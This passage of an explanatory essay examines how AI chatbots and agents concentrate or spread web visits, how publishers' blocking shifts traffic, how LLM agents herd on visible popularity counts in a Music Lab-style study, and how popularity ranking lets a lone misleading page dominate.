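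Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that sites funded by advertising earn between $9 and $31 per thousand page views. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, but its volunteers may have less reason to write and correct articles if fewer people read them, since earlier research suggests that audience size affects how much they contribute. The sources agents depend on could then gradually get worse, though nobody has yet measured this effect for AI Overviews.

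### Do chatbots concentrate visits?

People who use chatbots still visit websites, and researchers disagree about whether those visits go to fewer sites. In *Beyond Search* (2026), Gholami, Firullo and colleagues studied 4,394 Americans who adopted a language model between August 2023 and January 2024, and found that they visited more different websites per week afterward. The model may not have caused the increase, because people often try a new tool when they have a complicated task that involves many websites.

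Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 volunteers in more detail. In the five minutes after a query, the Herfindahl index of the sites people visited averaged 0.639 after a chatbot prompt and 0.644 after a search by the same group. Over whole browsing sessions, the chatbot figure was slightly higher, at 0.634 compared with 0.630 for search. These differences are too small to support the draft's occasional claim that chatbots spread people across a wider range of sites. It is safer to conclude, as the abstract does, that visits after chatbot use are no more concentrated than visits after a search.

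*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) reaches a very different result, using commercial estimates of visits to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025.

| Source of visits | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.0057 | 175 |
| Grok | 0.0166 | 60 |
| Perplexity | 0.0475 | 21 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fell between Grok and Perplexity. AI services sent visitors to a much narrower set of news sites than search did, and those sites had better ratings for factual accuracy.

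The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An index of 0.64 is equivalent to visits split equally among about 1.6 sites, so Gholami and colleagues measured how one person's next few visits divide, while Zhou and colleagues combined everyone's visits. A chatbot could send each person to as many sites as Google does and still send everyone to the same ones. The second result covers only news and media, and AI services still send so few visitors that the estimates for small sites may be poor.

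When large publishers block AI services, small ones don't seem to take their place. By the end of 2025, 3,224 of the 8,082 sites had at some point blocked at least one AI service. Blocking Perplexity cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46–48%. The lost visits went mostly to other sites of similar size. Since large publishers blocked most often, the large publishers that didn't block gained the most.

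### Varied answers from the same sources

A small simulation shows how answers can become more varied for each reader and more alike across readers. Twelve equally good pages about knotweed, A to L, are available to six homeowners. Searching alone, each homeowner opens two pages:

- Homeowner 1: A and B
- Homeowner 2: A and F
- Homeowner 3: A and C
- Homeowner 4: B and H
- Homeowner 5: D and J
- Homeowner 6: A and K

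Next, all six homeowners ask the same agent, which reads six pages for each of them. Five are always C, E, G, I and L. The sixth is A for four of the homeowners and K for the other two. Page C wrongly says that knotweed is dead once its leaves have gone.

| | Searching alone | Using one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pages behind each person's answer | 2 | 6 |
| Different pages across all six people | 8 | 7 |
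| Herfindahl index of all reading | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average Jaccard index between two people | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| People whose answer draws on page C | 1 | 6 |

Each answer now draws on three times as many pages, and the Herfindahl index has improved slightly. But any two homeowners have nearly the same sources, and all six are exposed to the mistake on page C, where before only one was. The agent might catch the mistake by comparing C with the other five pages. If it doesn't, all six homeowners get the same wrong answer and can't correct one another.

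Real agents differ greatly in how often they reuse the same sources. Of the two that Sharma and Suchdev tested, the OpenAI agent kept returning to the same few sources, as in the simulation, while the Anthropic agent's reports had few sources in common. Stored copies make agents' reading uniform in another way. If page C's author corrects the mistake, some services may keep giving everyone the old version for a day.

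### When agents follow a crowd

The agents in the simulation could not see one another's choices. If a website showed how many agents had used each source, or a search engine ranked pages by what agents opened, agents could copy one another's choices, as people do.

The classic experiment on people is Music Lab, a music site where visible download counts let early luck decide which songs became hits. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published it in 2006. They ran it twice, each time with 48 unfamiliar songs and nine copies of the site. Eight copies showed download counts, each based only on its own users' downloads, and the ninth hid the counts to measure each song's appeal without them. The counts had a stronger effect when the site listed the songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them over a grid.

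*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports a version from October 2026 with agents built on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, some saw a list sorted by those counts, and some saw no counts. Each group that saw counts had 720 agents, all using the same model.

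The researchers measured how far the counts had pulled a group away from independent judgement:

D = Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in a group that saw counts, and q is its share among agents that saw none. D is 0 if p equals q for every song. For two equally appealing songs, a 60–40 split gives about 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives about 0.37.

On average, D was about nine times as high for the models as for the people in Music Lab when the order was random, and about four times as high when the list was sorted. D varied widely between models. With sorted lists, it was close to the human figure for GPT-5 but more than eight times as high for the small model Gemma 3 4B. More capable models generally herded less.

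People also recovered from a bad start better than the models did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab groups that saw counts, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' appeal more closely than the first half did. With sorted lists, the models showed no such improvement on average. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices were a better predictor of later agents' recommendations than the songs' appeal was.

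Reading more helped. When agents could assess 12 songs instead of four, their choices stayed closer to independent judgement, although they still herded.

The comparison with people is rough because people listened to songs, while agents only read lyrics. Taste in songs is also a poor stand-in for judging evidence. An ordinary list of search results doesn't show how many agents chose each page, so the experiment is more relevant to places that display such numbers, such as online shops and software libraries.

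### How a few pages can beat many

When pages are ranked by popularity, the fewer pages take a particular side, the more traffic those pages can attract in total. Fabrizio Germano, Vicenç Gómez and Gaël Le Mens described this "few-get-richer" effect in 2019. It occurs when readers want different things and tend to click on whatever ranks highest.

Suppose 100 people a day search for a way to kill knotweed. Sixty want a standard treatment, 25 want a home remedy, and 15 have no preference and open the top result. Twelve pages recommend standard treatments, so each gets five of the 60 readers. Only one page claims vinegar kills knotweed permanently, so it gets all 25 who want a home remedy.

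If a standard page starts at the top, it gets its own five readers plus the 15 with no preference, for a total of 20. The vinegar page has 25, so it moves to the top and gets those 15 as well. It then has 40% of all readers, although only 25% were looking for anything like it.

If ten pages made the vinegar claim, each would get only two or three readers. Together they would get 25, fewer than the single vinegar page did, and a standard page that started at the top would stay there with 20. The example exaggerates the effect by dividing the 60 readers evenly. In practice, more of them would choose the highest standard page, which might then stay first.

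An agent that opens only the top result acts like one of the 15 readers with no preference. If search engines counted its choice as a click, it would help keep the vinegar page on top. An agent that reads all 13 pages can see that no other page makes the same claim as the vinegar page, and can check whether that page offers any evidence. But unless that reading affects the ranking, the vinegar page will still be first for the next person who searches.
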